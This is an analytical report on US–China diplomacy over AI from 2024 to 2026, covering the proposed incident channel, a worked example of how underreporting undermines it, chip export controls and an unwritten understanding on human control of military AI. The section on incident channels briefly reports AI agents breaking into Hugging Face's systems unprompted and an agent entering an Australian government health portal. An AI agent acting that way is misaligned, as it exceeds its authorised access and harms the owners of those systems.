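In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made the same commitment in 2022, so the main change was China's agreement. The statement was easy to agree to, because neither government was known to want a machine to make that decision, and it included no way to check compliance. Little more came of it at the time, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

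#### The agreements of May and September 2026

Donald Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry said afterwards that they had agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between the two governments. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the two sides would set up a "protocol" to keep the most powerful models away from criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors. This is one of the easier subjects to agree on, because neither country has to slow down to do it.

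Bessent said that China wanted to talk because the United States was ahead, and that keeping this lead was of the utmost importance (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). His explanation resembles the theory that the Senate's vote led the Soviets to change their minds in 1968. China could equally have wanted talks because it was worried about the technology, or because it hoped that better relations would bring fewer restrictions on chips.

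In September, after Xi's state visit to Washington, the US and Chinese governments announced plans to create a channel for dealing with AI incidents and to speed up their work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House also said the two governments would hold another high-level exchange on advanced AI by November (ChinaTechNews, *US, China agree on AI incident channel*, 2026). The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence" and used that term in the name of the talks.

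These announcements were about future steps. The summit itself ended without a formal agreement on AI, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) pointed out in *Before the first AI crisis*, an article for the Institute for Security and Technology. Trump also said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted the United States to stay ahead.

#### What an incident channel would need

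Recent accidents show how the channel might be used. In the attack described earlier, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems without being told to. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health data portal. If an American agent did the same to a Chinese ministry, Chinese officials would have to decide quickly whether it was an accident or an attack.

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told the US government broadcaster VOA that both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents. The governments would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and probably to appoint technical staff to handle the reports. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.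 His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks that use AI.

An example with invented numbers shows why Triolo's first requirement matters. Suppose that China finds an American AI agent in a hospital's computers and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the American government sent it. If the agent got there by accident, the American government would find out and call Beijing 80 per cent of the time. If the American government sent the agent as an attack, it would still call 40 per cent of the time and claim it was an accident.

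A call should then lower China's suspicion from 20 per cent to 11 per cent, while silence should raise it to 43 per cent. So a channel that works well also makes silence more alarming.

Now suppose that American companies rarely report accidents, so the government learns of only 30 per cent of them and calls China about those. It would still know about its own attacks. A call should then raise China's suspicion of an attack to 25 per cent, because the American government is more likely to call after launching an attack than after a company has an accident. The channel would be worse than useless, even though both governments had set it up in good faith and both answered the telephone.

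The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents had the advantage of naming the incidents that required a message. The military on each side also had custody of the weapons, so it was likely to know when something went wrong. By contrast, private companies build most advanced AI, and they may be slow to tell their governments about an embarrassing accident.

#### November 2026

On 10 November, a week before the next summit, Bessent described the plans in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises the text the Treasury released. The two sides expected to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. They also expected to set up a direct channel for promptly alerting each other to serious incidents with their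 own models.

Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He also warned that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's state news agency repeated only the friendlier part. In *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, Shi and Liu (2026) paraphrased him as saying that the countries were still establishing the dialogue, six months after their leaders had agreed to launch it.

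Six days after the speech, the US Commerce Department released new controls on advanced chips. Chinese companies that cannot buy the best chips have been able to rent them in data centres abroad. Under the new rule, exporters need a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre that already has the chips may also need permission to start renting them out in this way.

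The department also began requiring licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it feared that some were ending up in China. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the same day.

China's official account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains one sentence on AI, in which Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The leaders agreed to draw up an "action plan" for the relationship in general. The account does not mention the incident channel.

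On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. He called this one of the trip's main achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On its face this goes well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

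However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that neither government put it in a written statement after the talks. Xi's published remark about human control is broader and vaguer, and does not mention the military. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that the two governments have not said which actions count as major, what a human would have to do, or how anyone would monitor compliance. An officer who approves every machine recommendation within seconds might satisfy the wording. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders could come to rely on such recommendations under the pressure of war.

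#### What has been agreed and what operates

| Subject | What the governments have agreed or announced | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI | To hold one (May), with another exchange due by November (September) | The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen; it is unclear whether specialists met |
| Incident channel | To create one (September) | Not known to be open |
| Methods of testing models | Bessent expects the two sides to exchange them | Not known to have begun |
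| Human control of nuclear weapons | Both leaders affirmed it (2024) | No known means of checking |
| Human involvement in other military decisions | Both leaders agreed to it, according to Bessent | No published text |
| Military crises and accidents | To speed up crisis communications (September) | Officials met twice in November; a memorandum on preventing accidents is unfinished |

The military talks in the last row have gone furthest. Defence officials met in Washington for two days in early November to discuss crisis communication, and a working group discussed unsafe encounters between ships and aircraft in Shanghai later that month. But The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) also reports that progress on the memorandum had been slow, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves. These talks cover the armed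 forces generally and might not help if a private company's AI agent caused an incident.

Very little of this meets the conditions under which talk can stop a race. The most basic condition is that both sides prefer mutual restraint to being ahead, and the American government openly says it does not. In Shenzhen Trump said he opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology, although he added that people had to watch it and be careful. Bessent argued that an American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Neither government has proposed that either country slow down, so there is no promised halt for either side to trust or monitor.

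The governments are attempting something easier. Two countries in a prisoner's dilemma can still both benefit from knowing that a cyberattack was an accident, because neither gives up any of its lead by calling the other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship would allow. In his view, China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. He still thought talking could help both governments understand the risks.

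One of the earlier conditions seems to hold, because the people talking are the ones who decide. Trump and Xi have discussed the subject themselves at three meetings in a year. But an understanding that depends on two men may not outlast them. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* also reports that officials in Beijing attribute the latest chip controls to divisions within the American government. If they are right, Xi cannot be sure how much a promise from Trump covers.

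China may take the chip controls as a sign that the United States is committed to winning no matter what China does, in which case Chinese restraint would achieve nothing. Or it may see them as consistent policy from a government that has always been open about wanting the lead, and find American statements about accidents more believable because they are unsentimental. Bessent clearly prefers the second reading, and said that the agreement on military decisions had nothing to do with competition. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, though Xi welcomed Trump warmly a few days later.

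There is also some risk that both sides are collecting things to trade in negotiations. The model of talks and arming discussed earlier shows that governments may strengthen their positions because they expect to negotiate. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), an article on a German investors' website, reports that China has announced export controls on some robots and their parts, starting on 29 December, and that restrictions on selected AI products may follow. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. Accumulating export controls is less dangerous than accumulating missiles, but each new control gives the other side another reason to doubt that cooperation on safety will last.

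Exchanging testing methods could matter most in the long run, because it is the only part of the plan that might change what either government believes about the danger. Each could try the other's tests on its own models. But the exchange could also reveal ways to improve those models, so officials on both sides will have reasons to share as little as possible. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University suggested starting with a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them within its own system. The two governments were at roughly that stage in Geneva in 2024, as were American and Soviet scientists in 1964.

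Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December, with AI regulation reportedly among the subjects. A list of the incidents that require one government to call the other, or the name of an office that will answer, would be better evidence of progress than another statement that the leaders agree.
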